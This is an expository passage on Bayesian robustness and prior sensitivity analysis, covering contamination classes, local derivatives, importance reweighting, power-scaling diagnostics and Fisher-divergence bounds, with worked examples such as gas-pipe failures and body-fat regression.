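Smoothness also doesn't remove the problem of dimension. Suppose, in the running example, the contaminations must be mixtures of normal densities with variance 1. The one that best fits the measurement makes it 1.8 times as probable as the base prior does. With ten unknowns, each measured at 1.5, this factor becomes about 320. A 10% smooth contamination can therefore outweigh the base prior in the posterior by about 36 to 1.

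Sometimes an expert can describe each unknown separately but not how they are related. The class then contains every joint prior with the given marginal distributions (the distributions of the single unknowns). For two unknowns with cumulative probabilities Π₁ and Π₂, the joint cumulative probability satisfies

max{Π₁(θ₁) + Π₂(θ₂) − 1, 0} ≤ Π(θ₁, θ₂) ≤ min{Π₁(θ₁), Π₂(θ₂)}.

The bounds correspond to perfect dependence in opposite directions, which the expert may consider impossible. Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ each have the base prior and one measurement of 1.5. The posterior mean of θ₁ is 1 if they are independent, 1.2 if θ₂ always equals θ₁, and 0 if θ₂ always equals −θ₁, because the two measurements then cancel.

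### Using a wide range to choose the next question

When the range is too wide, the analyst can ask the expert for more prior information and can use the calculation to decide what to ask. In an example from Ruggeri, the number of accidents at a company with n workers follows a Poisson distribution with mean nθ, where θ is the accident rate per worker. The prior quartiles of θ are 0.38, 0.58 and 0.98. The expected rate for 1988 ranged from 0.05 to 0.58 over all priors with these quartiles.

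Ruggeri then used a derivative of the expected rate with respect to the prior, which is a sum with one term for each interval between quartiles. The interval from 0 to 0.38 contributed most. Splitting it in two, with a probability for each part, reduced the range to 0.15 to 0.24. The original class let a prior put the lowest quarter of its probability almost at zero. A single accident all but rules out a rate that low, so the posterior then lies almost entirely above 0.38. Ruggeri names no source for the example, but it probably comes from *Bayesian Forecasting for Accident Proneness Evaluation* (Insua, Martin, Ruggeri and colleagues, 1999), which combined expert opinion with data to help insurers assess their customers.

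Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, worked out when such questions help. In their example, the measurement is 1.5, and the quantity of interest, the posterior probability that θ is at most 0, is 0.11 under the base prior. They allow a 20% contamination that fixes the prior probabilities below −0.954, between −0.954 and 0.954, and above 0.954 at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. This keeps the outer quartiles in place but lets the median move from 0.

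Over this class the probability ranges from 0.08 to 0.20. The middle interval matters most, because a prior can move the contaminating half of its probability to either side of zero. Contaminating only the middle interval gives a range 0.09 wide, compared with less than 0.02 for the upper interval. Moreno and colleagues prove that the full range is at least as wide as the range from any one interval, so further questions about the tails could never narrow the full range to less than 0.09. Fixing the prior probability between −0.954 and 0 at 0.25 narrows the range to between 0.09 and 0.15.

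That improvement assumes that the expert's answer agrees with the base prior. Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of question also depends on the measurement. An expert who has seen the measurement may not be able to answer as if they had not.

They also argue that experts are usually less sure of a prior's tails than of its middle, so the share ε should vary by interval, from perhaps 0.1 in the middle to 0.4 in the tails. With no contamination in the middle interval and 50% in the tails, the probability that θ is at most 0 ranges from 0.10 to 0.16. The paper reports a width of 0.04 for this class and 0.09 for uniform 20% contamination. Direct calculation gives 0.06 and 0.12, but with either set of figures, doubt about the tails matters little here because the question concerns the middle.

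### Should the likelihood vary too?

Pericchi's reason for leaving the likelihood out of the class is that model selection and hypothesis tests deal more effectively with uncertainty about it, even though that uncertainty is typically more important than uncertainty about the prior. Shyamalkumar (2000) tests this argument by comparing normal and Cauchy likelihoods. Ruggeri reports the ranges of the posterior mean for the same base prior, with mean 0 and variance 1, when the 10% contamination can have any shape.

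| Observation x | Normal likelihood | Cauchy likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 to 1.45 | 0.86 to 1.38 |
| 4 | 1.85 to 4.48 | 0.52 to 3.30 |
| 6 | 2.61 to 8.48 | 0.20 to 5.54 |

Direct calculation gives a largest value closer to 8.6 than to 8.48, which does not affect the comparison. At x = 2 the choice of likelihood hardly matters. At x = 6 the estimate can be well above the observation under the normal likelihood and close to zero under the Cauchy likelihood.

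The two ranges overlap a lot because arbitrary contaminations make both wide. If the contaminations must be symmetric with a single peak at zero, the ranges at x = 4 are 1.96 to 3.34 for the normal likelihood and 0.57 to 1.62 for the Cauchy, and they no longer overlap. A careful choice of priors can therefore leave the likelihood as the main source of disagreement.

Model selection between likelihoods also depends on the prior. Under the base prior, an observation of 6 is about 185 times as probable with the Cauchy likelihood as with the normal one. Moving 10% of the prior probability to the point 6 reduces that factor to 1.3. To vary the likelihood without a large class, an analyst can use a family with one extra parameter for the thickness of the tails. Ruggeri lists one from Box and Tiao (1962), which includes the normal distribution and the heavier-tailed double exponential.

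### The objection from convenience

Ruggeri complains that many classes were chosen for mathematical convenience, and that ranges are hard to compute for some meaningful classes, such as single-peaked priors with generalised moment conditions. Parametric families can also be criticised as choices of convenience. Arias-Nicolás and colleagues, including Ruggeri, make this criticism of earlier studies of cast-iron gas pipes in a city network, which used gamma or lognormal priors for the failure rates although nothing the experts had said suggested either shape.

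They started from the experts' opinions and added as few assumptions as possible. The network had eight kinds of pipe, which differed in diameter, depth and location. The fourteen experts could not state failure rates, but they could say which of two kinds was more likely to leak. A standard procedure converted each expert's comparisons into a failure rate for each kind. The class for each kind contained every prior whose quartiles matched those of the fourteen experts' rates.

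In Ruggeri's results, the posterior mean for small, shallow pipes under streets ranges from 0.147 to 0.305 failures per kilometre per year. For large, shallow pipes under streets it ranges from 0.116 to 0.167, so the ranges overlap and the replacement order is unclear. With seven quantiles instead of three, the ranges narrow to 0.187 to 0.249 and 0.127 to 0.147, and the small pipes come first in the replacement order under every prior in the class. Large, deep pipes under streets had the highest raw failure rate, but that rate was based on three failures along 2.8 km. Their posterior mean ranges from 0.096 to 0.126, which is below both of the other groups.

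This approach avoids an arbitrary formula for the prior, but the narrower ranges did not come from new information. The sets of three and seven quantiles summarise the same fourteen opinions, and seven quantiles divide these into eight groups averaging fewer than two experts each. The class also treats disagreement between experts as one person's uncertainty. Arias-Nicolás and colleagues suggest that the analysis can also be read as imitating an interview with a single expert, who gives three quantiles and then seven. In a real interview, the additional quantiles would be new information.

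## How is the effect of a very small change in the prior measured?

Finding a range means searching a whole class of priors for each quantity of interest, which becomes impractical with many unknowns. Local sensitivity analysis replaces the search with a derivative. The analyst chooses a direction in which the prior might be wrong, moves the base prior a very small distance that way, and computes how fast the posterior quantity changes. For a contamination q, the prior is π_ε = (1 − ε)π0 + εq, and the local sensitivity of the expectation of h in the direction q is

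D(q) = d/dε E_ε(h | x), evaluated at ε = 0.

### The derivative for a contaminated prior

Let ρ0 and ρ_q be the posterior expectations of h under π0 and q. Since the posterior under π_ε mixes the two posteriors, its expectation is ρ0 + λ(ρ_q − ρ0), where λ = εm_q / ((1 − ε)m0 + εm_q) is the weight on the posterior under q. At ε = 0 the weight λ is zero and its slope is m_q/m0, so

D(q) = (m_q / m0) × (ρ_q − ρ0).

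The ratio m_q/m0 is how many times more probable the data are under the contamination q than under the base prior. The difference ρ_q − ρ0 is how far the conclusion would move if q replaced the base prior. The contamination matters only if both are sizeable. A prior concentrated at θ = 50 implies a very different conclusion from the base prior, but it gives a measurement of 1.5 almost no probability, so mixing a small amount of it into the base prior barely changes the conclusion.

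Gustafson (1996), in *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations*, credits this formula to several papers from the early 1990s, including Ruggeri and Wasserman (1993). Persi Diaconis and David Freedman had used a similar derivative for the whole posterior in 1986.

In the running example, if the contamination puts all its mass at t, the derivative of the posterior mean is (t − 1) p(1.5 | t)/0.158. It ranges from −0.87 at t = 0.22 to 2.38 at t = 2.28. A 10% contamination should therefore raise the mean by at most 0.24 or lower it by at most 0.09. The exact limits are 0.22 and 0.09.

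The approximation is much worse when the data conflict with the prior. At x = 4 the largest derivative is 40.4, which predicts that a 10% contamination could raise the mean by 4.0, from 2.67 to 6.7. That is well beyond the measurement itself. The exact maximum is an increase of 1.46. For a given q, the exact shift is

εD(q) / (1 + ε(m_q/m0 − 1)),

and the derivative leaves out the denominator. At x = 1.5 the denominator for the worst contamination is 1.09, but at x = 4 it is about 3. An analyst who has already computed m_q/m0 can make this correction at no extra cost.

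### Derivatives as posterior covariances

Many analysts want to know what happens when they change a hyperparameter ω, such as the prior variance. The posterior expectation of h is ∫ h p(x | θ) π(θ; ω) dθ divided by ∫ p(x | θ) π(θ; ω) dθ. The derivative of π with respect to ω equals π times s, where s(θ) = ∂ log π(θ; ω)/∂ω. Applying the quotient rule then gives E(hs | x) − E(h | x) E(s | x), so

dE(h | x)/dω = Cov(h(θ), s(θ) | x).

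When a hyperparameter changes slightly, the posterior mean of a quantity of interest changes at a rate equal to the posterior covariance between that quantity and s, the derivative of the log prior with respect to the hyperparameter. For a change in the prior variance v, the part of s that depends on θ is θ²/(2v²), which is θ²/8 at v = 2. The posterior has mean 1 and variance 2/3, so the covariance of θ and θ² is 2 × 1 × 2/3 = 4/3, and dividing by 8 gives 1/6. This agrees with the 0.17 found earlier by differentiating the formula for the posterior mean. For a change in the prior mean, s is θ/2 plus a constant, and the covariance is 1/3.

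Contamination follows the same pattern. The derivative of log π_ε at ε = 0 is q/π0 − 1, and Gustafson proves that D(q) is the posterior covariance of h and q/π0. The two formulas for D(q) agree because the posterior mean of q/π0 is m_q/m0.

With this identity, local analysis takes little computation because every covariance comes from the base posterior. If a model has 20 hyperparameters and the analyst cares about 50 quantities, one set of posterior draws yields all 1,000 derivatives, with no need to refit the model or compute a marginal likelihood. Software described in the next section relies on this. The identity fails for a hyperparameter that sets the endpoint of the prior, such as the upper limit of a uniform distribution, because the log prior has no useful derivative there. The covariance is also hard to estimate from draws when q is a narrow spike, since few or no draws land on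 it.

### How large is a small change?

To find the worst direction, the analyst must decide which changes to the prior count as equally large. Gustafson adds a non-negative function u to the base prior, rescales the result, and measures the size of the change by

(∫ (u/π0)^p π0 dθ)^(1/p),

for some p between 1 and infinity. With p = 1 the size is the total probability added, and the priors within a given size form an ε-contamination class. With p = ∞ it is the largest value of u/π0, and the priors form a density-ratio class. Values between these give classes of intermediate size. The worst-case derivative depends heavily on p, as the running example shows.

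| Measure of size | Largest derivative of the mean, x = 1.5 | Largest derivative of the mean, x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (contamination) | 2.38 | 40.4 |
| p = 2 | 0.76 | 2.70 |
| p = ∞ (density ratio) | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With p = ∞, the derivative is half the average distance of θ from its posterior mean. For a normal prior and likelihood, this distance does not depend on the measurement, so the derivative cannot be used to detect a conflict between the prior and the measurement. Ruggeri and Wasserman's *Density based classes of priors* (1995) obtains the same derivative by differentiating the ends of the global range, and uses it to approximate that range. The approximation works well for narrow classes. If the prior can rise by up to 10% at any point relative to the others, the derivative predicts a shift of 0.033 in the running example, and the exact shift is 0.031. If the prior can double,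 the derivative predicts 0.33 and the exact shift is 0.23.

Gustafson prefers p = 2 because the derivative depends sensibly on both the measurement and the amount of data only in that case. The worst change is also smooth for p = 2, whereas the worst changes for p = 1 are spikes. But, as Gustafson concedes, a change of size 0.1 on the p = 2 scale has no plain meaning, whereas an expert can think about a 10% contamination.

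A derivative also changes with the units of θ, so Ruggeri and Wasserman suggested dividing it by the posterior standard deviation. In the running example with p = 1, a 10% contamination moves the mean by up to 0.24, or 0.29 posterior standard deviations, so uncertainty about the prior is small compared with the posterior uncertainty. At x = 4 the predicted shift is almost five posterior standard deviations.

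### Derivatives that do not shrink as data accumulate

A measure of sensitivity should fall as data accumulate, because the true range of the posterior mean does, but the derivative with p = 1 does not fall. Suppose the analyst in the running example takes n measurements that average 1.5 and allows any 10% contamination.

| Measurements | Largest derivative of the mean | Predicted largest increase | Exact largest increase |
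|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.38 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1.62 | 0.16 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 1.52 | 0.15 | 0.016 |

The derivative converges to about 1.51. Gustafson proves that in general its limit is inversely proportional to the density of the base prior at the true value, so if that density is low, the posterior remains sensitive to the prior however many measurements there are.

The formula for D(q) explains the failure. As n grows, a contamination concentrated near the average measurement fits the data increasingly better than the base prior, which spreads its probability over values the data have ruled out. The largest possible m_q/m0 rises in proportion to √n, from 2.5 to 25 to 248 in the three rows. But a contamination that still fits the data can move the mean only by a distance that shrinks like 1/√n, so the two effects cancel in the product. In the exact calculation, the weight λ cannot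 exceed 1, so the shift shrinks with the distance. The derivative describes the exact shift only when ε is much smaller than m0/m_q, which means well below 1/248 for 10,000 measurements.

For a posterior probability, nothing offsets the growth. However many measurements there are, a contamination just outside the 95% credible interval changes the interval's probability from 0.95 to 0, so the derivative grows like √n. It is −1.3 for one measurement, −4.0 for 100 and −35 for 10,000. Extrapolating from the last value, a 10% contamination would lower the probability by 3.5, which is impossible. The sensitivity is real, though, since the exact lower bound on the interval's probability under 10% contamination also falls, from 0.82 to 0.65 to 0.19. The interval narrows along with the posterior, so there is always a point just outside it that fits the data well.

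More parameters make the problem worse. With k parameters, Gustafson finds that the derivative of a posterior mean behaves like n^((k/p − 1)/2). It shrinks as n grows only if p is greater than k, so a model with ten parameters needs p above 10, which admits only priors quite close to the base prior.

Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, studied the whole posterior instead of one expectation. They divided the distance between two posteriors by the distance between their priors and let the change in the prior shrink to zero. With total variation distance and no restriction on the contamination, the largest possible limit of this ratio is the peak of the likelihood divided by m0, and it grows like n^(k/2).

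Gustafson and Wasserman prove that the worst case still grows like n^(k/2) even if point masses are banned. They raise the base prior by a small percentage within a tiny region around the best-fitting value, which keeps every new prior within a narrow density-ratio band. As the region shrinks, the ratio of the two distances approaches the posterior density divided by the prior density at that value, which grows with the data. The same growth occurs when they replace total variation with divergences such as Kullback-Leibler, defined below.

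### Restricting the directions

Since the worst directions are often absurd, one reply is to consider only believable ones. Giordano (2015) found that two parameters of a fitted model were highly sensitive only to prior mass packed tightly around the posterior, and dismissed such a change to the prior as unrealistic. Gustafson and Wasserman first restricted the contaminations to normal distributions with the same variance as the base prior. For a normal prior with mean μ and variance τ², and n measurements with average x̄ and error variance σ², the worst case is then roughly

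(σ/√n)/τ × exp((x̄ − μ)²/(cτ²)), with c between 1.5 and 2.

The standard error of the average, in units of the prior standard deviation, is multiplied by a factor that grows with the conflict between prior and data. For 100 measurements averaging 1.5 in the running example, the product is between 0.12 and 0.15, whereas the unrestricted measure gives 25.

Their preferred version lets q be any normal distribution, but changes the prior by multiplying it by a small power of q/π0 instead of mixing in q. The sensitivity in the direction q is then the posterior variance of log(q/π0) divided by its prior variance, and this ratio can be estimated from posterior draws alone. In the normal model, the worst-case sensitivity falls like 1/n. The method can also measure how changing one parameter's prior affects another parameter's posterior. In an example with two parameters, where the prior and the measurement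 errors both had a correlation of 1/2, changing the first parameter's prior affected the second's posterior about a quarter as much as the first's.

Moreno and colleagues restrict the directions in which the prior can change by keeping the expert's quartiles fixed. In their example, where the question is whether θ is at most 0, the worst-case derivative at x = 1.5 is 0.08 for changes to the prior below −0.954, 0.63 for changes between −0.954 and 0.954, and 0.23 for changes above 0.954. Each figure is per unit of prior probability moved. They concede that such a number is hard to interpret alone and use the three only for comparison. The derivatives rank the three regions in the same order as the exact ranges do, and they take less computation.

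Maroufy and Marriott (2015), in *Local and global robustness in conjugate Bayesian analysis*, instead add to the base prior multiples of its second, third and fourth derivatives with respect to the prior mean, which leaves that mean unchanged. The exact shift in the posterior mean is again a covariance divided by a correction factor. For 15 observations from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and a normal prior with mean 2 and variance 1, the worst prior in this class moved the posterior mean by 1.2 posterior standard deviations. They conclude that even plausibly small changes to a convenient prior can cause serious bias.

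However, their coefficients give a prior that looks very different from the base prior. It has a variance of about 4.6 instead of 1, three peaks, and almost no density near 0.95, which is close to the mean of the distribution that generated the data. An expert who chose the base prior would be unlikely to accept it. Fixing a few features of the prior does not guarantee that the remaining ways it can change are reasonable.

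### Changing the distance

Smith and Rigat (2011), in *Isoseparation and robustness in parametric Bayesian inference*, argue that the growth comes from the choice of distance. The total variation distance between two priors depends on where most of their probability lies, while the data concentrate the posterior in a small region that may hold little of that prior probability. They therefore compare two priors f and g only within a region A, using the largest difference in log(f/g) between any two points of A. Bayes' rule multiplies both densities by the same likelihood, which cancels in the ratio, so this separation is the same for the posteriors as for the priors.

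The running example's base prior can be compared with a normal prior that has mean 0.5 and the same variance. The log of their ratio is a straight line with slope 1/4, so the separation over the 95% credible interval, which is 3.20 wide, is 0.80. After 100 measurements the interval is 0.39 wide and the separation is 0.10. Smith and Rigat show that if the two priors are similarly smooth and their tails do not differ too much, the total variation distance between the posteriors shrinks at close to 1/√n. This holds even under misspecification, because both posteriors then concentrate on the same wrong value. The result depends heavily on the smoothness condition, which excludes the narrow bumps that made the earlier measure grow. The analyst has to defend that exclusion on other grounds.

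### Comparing whole posteriors

Besides total variation, two measures of distance between distributions are common in this work. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, is the average of log(p/q) under p. The Fisher-Rao distance, which Kurtek and Bharath (2014), in *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis with Fisher-Rao Metric*, recommend, starts from the square roots of the densities. The square of √p integrates to 1, so each distribution corresponds to a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the distance between two distributions is the angle between their points:

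d(p, q) = arccos ∫ √(p(θ) q(θ)) dθ.

It is the same in both directions and never exceeds π/2 (about 1.57). Doubling the prior variance from 2 to 4 in the running example gives the following values.

| Measure | Between the priors | Between the posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Kullback-Leibler, from old to new | 0.097 | 0.033 |
| Kullback-Leibler, from new to old | 0.153 | 0.039 |
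| Fisher-Rao | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The values can be compared by converting each to the distance, in standard deviations, that a normal distribution would have to move to produce it. For the posteriors, this distance is 0.25 for total variation, 0.26 and 0.28 for the two Kullback-Leibler values, and 0.27 for Fisher-Rao. By any of these measures, doubling the prior variance is equivalent to moving the posterior by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The posterior mean moves from 1 to 1.2, which is 0.24 standard deviations.

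The measures can disagree when the distributions differ in shape. Kurtek and Bharath compare a standard normal distribution with a strongly skewed version of it. The Fisher-Rao distance is 0.67, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 6.67 in one direction and 0.55 in the other. Shifting a normal distribution by 1.4, 3.7 and 1.1 standard deviations, respectively, would give the same values. The larger divergence is the average of log(p/q) when p is the normal distribution and q is the skewed one. It is large because the normal distribution often takes values far below zero, where the skewed distribution has almost no density.

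Kurtek and Bharath also replace the ordinary contamination with a path along the sphere. The prior moves a fraction ε of the way along the arc from √π0 to √q. The derivative of a posterior expectation along this path is again a posterior covariance. They tested the distance on a model of whether bacteria were present in patients over several weeks, with a prior on how much patients vary. Four reasonable alternatives to that prior moved the posteriors of the treatment and time effects by Fisher-Rao distances between 0.03 and 0.07, or at most about a seventh of a standard deviation. A deliberately poor prior moved them by 0.34 to 0.38.

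Gustafson and Wasserman calibrate their preferred measure differently, by finding the number of measurements, n, that gives the same value in a reference problem. That problem has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and n measurements that average exactly 0, so the measure equals 1/(n + 1). In the running example the measure is 0.73, which corresponds to about 0.4 of a measurement. If the instrument had shown 0, the measure would have been 1/3, which corresponds to two measurements. At x = 4 it is 2.8, which no n can match because the measure in the reference problem is at most 1. This calibration therefore fails when the prior and the data conflict strongly, but a value above 1 still means that some small changes move the posterior further than they move the prior.

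## How can sensitivity be measured from a single model fit?

Changing the prior takes one line of arithmetic in the running example, but in most applied models it means running a simulation again. Ohkubo and Iba (2026) report in *PosCoSeA* that one fit of a model of Swiss bird numbers took about 1.2 hours, so an analyst who wanted to try four alternatives to each of ten priors would need about two more days of computing. The methods in this section reuse one set of posterior draws, or one approximate fit, for every comparison.

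### Reweighting the draws

Changing the prior leaves the likelihood alone. The posterior under a new prior π* therefore differs from the base posterior, up to a constant, only by the factor

w(θ) = π*(θ) / π0(θ).

Importance weighting keeps the draws θ₁, …, θ_S from the base posterior, gives each one the weight w, and replaces ordinary averages with weighted ones:

E*(h | x) ≈ Σ w(θ_s) h(θ_s) / Σ w(θ_s).

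Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the unknown constant, so the analyst does not need the marginal likelihood. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2017) shows that differentiating this weighted average with respect to a hyperparameter gives the sample version of the posterior covariance from the previous section. For a tiny change of prior, reweighting therefore agrees with the local derivative.

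If the prior variance in the running example rises from 2 to 4, each draw's weight is proportional to exp(θ²/8), so a draw at 2 counts 1.65 times as much as a draw at 0. The weighted mean is 1.2, the correct value under the new prior. Unequal weights reduce precision, but the 4,000 weighted draws are still about as precise as 3,600 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting fails when the new prior is far from the old one. If the new prior has variance 2 but mean 5, the weights are proportional to exp(2.5θ), and the 4,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 60. If the prior mean is 10, the new posterior is centred at 4.33, while the largest of 4,000 draws from the base posterior is usually near 4. A weighted average of the draws can't exceed the largest draw, so no choice of weights gives the right posterior mean.

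A new prior that is much wider than the old one causes a different failure. If the base prior had variance 1/2 and the alternative variance 4, a few rare draws far from zero would carry enormous weights, and the variance of the weights would be infinite. A particular set of draws might include none of these, and the estimate would then look stable but be wrong. When reweighting from variance 4 to variance 1/2, the weights are bounded, and 4,000 draws give an effective sample size of about 2,200. Sugasawa (2024), in *Prior Sensitivity Analysis without Model Re-fit*, therefore recommends fitting the model with the widest prior under consideration and reweighting towards narrower ones.

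Sugasawa's own contribution is a pair of formulas for the distance between the two posteriors. Write r(θ) for the ratio π*(θ)/π0(θ), and let E denote an average over the base posterior. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base posterior to the new one is

log E(r) − E(log r),

and the squared Hellinger distance, which always lies between 0 and 1, is

1 − E(√r) / √E(r).

For the change of variance from 2 to 4, these formulas give 0.033 and 0.009, and the first value agrees with the direct calculation in the previous section. The formulas fail in the same cases as importance sampling because E(r) is the average importance weight, although Sugasawa presents them as free of importance sampling. The advice about wide priors implies the same limitation.

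The formulas need so little computation that one can scan a whole grid of priors. Sugasawa did this for tumour counts in 71 groups of rats, where the tumour rates follow a beta distribution. Changing the gamma priors on that distribution's two shape parameters altered the posterior noticeably. When Sugasawa instead described the distribution by its mean and spread, and put gamma priors on simple functions of those, similar changes had little effect. The data constrain the mean and spread much more than they constrain each shape parameter separately. The scan also included alternatives wider than the base prior, where the estimates are least reliable.

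### Power-scaling

An analyst who reweights still has to choose the alternative priors. Kallioinen and colleagues automate this choice by raising the existing prior to a power α. A power above 1 strengthens the prior, and a power below 1 weakens it. For a normal prior, this divides the variance by α, so a base prior with variance 2 has variance 1 when α = 2 and variance 4 when α = 1/2. Raising the likelihood to a power has a similar effect to having more or fewer observations. Their package, priorsense, implements this method.

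1. Fit the model once and keep the posterior draws.
2. Choose α close to 1. The package uses 1.01 and 1/1.01.
3. Give each draw the weight π0(θ)^(α − 1) for a change in the prior, or p(x | θ)^(α − 1) for a change in the likelihood.
4. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights and replace them with smoothed values. The shape of the fitted tail shows whether the weights are reliable. If they are not, a further step shifts and rescales the draws to fit the new posterior better.
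5. Compare the weighted draws with the unweighted ones.

The derivative of the posterior mean with respect to log₂ α is ln 2 times the posterior covariance between θ and the log prior. In the running example, it is 0.693 × (−1/4) × 4/3 = −0.23 per doubling of the prior's strength, compared with an exact change of −0.25. With 4,000 independent draws, the estimate of the derivative has a standard error of about 0.007.

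To compare whole distributions, Kallioinen and colleagues use the cumulative Jensen-Shannon distance. It works with the cumulative distributions P and Q, which an analyst can read off weighted draws without estimating a density. First define

C(P, Q) = ∫ P log₂(2P/(P + Q)) dθ + (1/(2 ln 2)) ∫ (Q − P) dθ.

The distance is then

√[(C(P, Q) + C(Q, P)) / ∫ (P + Q) dθ],

which lies between 0 and 1. The package averages the distances for α = 1.01 and α = 1/1.01 and divides by log₂ 1.01, which gives a rate per doubling. The threshold for concern is 0.05. For a standard normal posterior, this corresponds to the mean shifting by about 0.3 standard deviations, or the standard deviation changing by about 30%, when α doubles.

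### Conflict or weak data?

Kallioinen and colleagues interpret the posterior's sensitivities to the prior and the likelihood together. If the posterior responds to the likelihood but hardly to the prior, the data dominate. If it responds to both, the prior and data may be in conflict. If it responds to the prior but barely to the likelihood, the data are weak relative to the prior.

As an example of weak data, suppose a researcher expects a rare event in about one case in 1,000 and observes 100 cases without it. If the prior for the rate is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 999, the posterior mean is 1/1,100. Squaring the likelihood lowers it by 8%, to 1/1,200, whereas squaring the prior density cuts it almost in half, to 1/2,098.

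The running example shows how the measure behaves as a conflict grows. The values below are approximate and assume 4,000 draws.

| Observation x | Prior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Both values rise with the conflict, but they already exceed the threshold at x = 1.5, where the measurement does not conflict with the prior. The prior's ordinary pull towards zero is enough to cause this. So high values for both mean that the prior and the data each influence the answer, and the analyst has to check separately whether they conflict.

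A regression on body fat shows how the diagnostic can reveal a badly scaled prior. Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat percentage from thirteen measurements, such as age, weight and wrist circumference, and gave every coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimates looked reasonable, but prior sensitivity was 0.12 for the wrist coefficient and at most 0.03 for every other coefficient. Likelihood sensitivity for the wrist coefficient was 0.09. Wrist circumference has a variance of only 0.83, compared with 102.65 for abdomen circumference, so a one-unit difference in wrist size is a large difference between people. Its coefficient can be correspondingly large, and the common prior was too narrow for it. After they rescaled the priors to the spread of each predictor, the wrist coefficient moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and its prior sensitivity fell to 0.00.

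They defend this change by arguing that the original prior was narrow by accident. If an expert had chosen it deliberately, changing it because of the warning might have been wrong. They advise against repeatedly adjusting priors to make the warnings disappear.

Data on 200 Swiss banknotes, half of them counterfeit, show the opposite problem. Six measurements separate the genuine notes from the counterfeits perfectly, so the likelihood favours ever larger coefficients and only the prior limits their size. All six coefficients had prior sensitivities between 0.07 and 0.25, but four had likelihood sensitivities below 0.05. Only the other two reached the threshold for both, which the rule classes as conflict, even though perfect separation affects the whole model. In a simulation where the true coefficients moved steadily further from a fixed prior, likelihood sensitivity eventually began to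 fall because the prior had started to dominate, so a severe conflict can look like weak data.

The diagnostic also works on derived quantities. For a model of crime rates in 47 US states, Kallioinen and colleagues put a prior directly on R², the share of variation the model explains. A Beta(3, 7) prior had a sensitivity of 0.17 and gave a posterior median of 0.42. A Beta(0.45, 1.05) prior had a sensitivity of 0.02 and gave a median of 0.72. Both priors have a mean of 0.3, but the second is much less concentrated around it.

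A low value is weaker evidence than a high one, because power-scaling changes a prior in only one way. A uniform prior stays the same when raised to any power, so its measured sensitivity is always zero. A normal prior centred at 0 stays normal and centred at 0, so power-scaling can't test the effect of moving the prior's centre or giving it heavier tails. For example, raising the expert's normal prior to a power never produces the Cauchy prior that fitted the same statements.

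Kallioinen and colleagues found a related limit when they reanalysed the bacteria model that Kurtek and Bharath had used. From a single fit, they detected that the parameter for variation between patients was sensitive to its deliberately poor prior. They detected no sensitivity in the treatment effects, although these did change between full fits under different priors.

The analyst must also decide which priors to scale. In a hierarchical model, where one parameter's prior depends on another parameter, scaling the priors at every level affects the lower-level parameters both directly and through the upper level, and the two effects may oppose each other. Kallioinen and colleagues scale only the top-level priors.

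### Comparing slopes

Importance weights become useless when the new posterior lies away from the draws. Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol (2026), in *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference*, avoid weights by comparing the slopes of the two log posteriors at each draw. Their measure is the Fisher divergence,

FD(λ) = E ‖∇ log p0(θ | x) − ∇ log p_λ(θ | x)‖²,

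where p0 is the base posterior, p_λ the posterior with hyperparameters λ, ∇ the vector of slopes with respect to θ, and E an average over the base posterior. The marginal likelihood does not depend on θ, so it disappears from the slopes. If only the prior changes, the likelihood cancels as well and the formula compares the slopes of the log priors.

In the running example, the log priors with variances 2 and 4 have slopes −θ/2 and −θ/4. These differ by θ/4, and the squared difference, θ²/16, averages 0.104 over the base posterior. The same draws can be used for every λ, and each λ requires only a plain average over them. The global sensitivity of a class is the largest value of FD minus the smallest, and the smallest is zero if the class contains the base prior.

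Odnoblyudova and colleagues use FD to bound more familiar quantities when every posterior in the class is sufficiently peaked. If the second derivative of each log posterior is at most −k everywhere, for some positive k, then each posterior mean is within √FD/k of the base mean, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base posterior is at most FD/(2k). For the prior variance of 4, k is 1.25, so the mean can move by at most 0.26 and the divergence is at most 0.042. The exact values are 0.20 and 0.033. For the prior with mean 10 that made importance weighting impossible, the slopes differ by 5 everywhere and k is 1.5. The bound on the mean's shift is therefore 3.33, and the mean moves by exactly that much.

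Requiring the curvature only in the tails still gives bounds on changes in the mean and covariance, but the constants are harder to find. This weaker condition excludes posteriors with tails like those of the Student-t, Laplace and gamma distributions. An analyst with such a posterior can still compute FD, but the bounds do not apply.

Finding the worst prior in a class is easy for many common priors, including the normal, gamma and beta families. If the analyst describes the prior by its natural parameters, the slope of the log prior is linear in them and FD is a convex quadratic. For a normal prior with mean μ and variance σ², the natural parameters are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). A convex function on a region with flat sides is largest at a corner, so the analyst only has to check the corners. In one test, Odnoblyudova and colleagues used a base prior with mean 2 and standard deviation 4, and let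 the prior mean range from −10 to 10 and the prior standard deviation from 2 to 5. This class has four corners in natural parameters, and the worst was mean −10 with standard deviation 2. FD is not convex in μ and σ, so checking the corners isn't enough if the analyst uses those parameters directly.

The number of corners doubles with each hyperparameter. A model of June temperatures at Kilpisjärvi in Finland has seven parameters and fourteen hyperparameters, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 corners. Because the priors on the seven parameters were independent, FD split into seven separate sums with four corners each, so only 28 corners needed checking. Drawing the posterior sample took about 15 seconds, and a general-purpose search for the worst prior took about as long. Checking all 16,384 corners was about 500 times faster than the search, and checking only the 28 was about 1,000 times faster.

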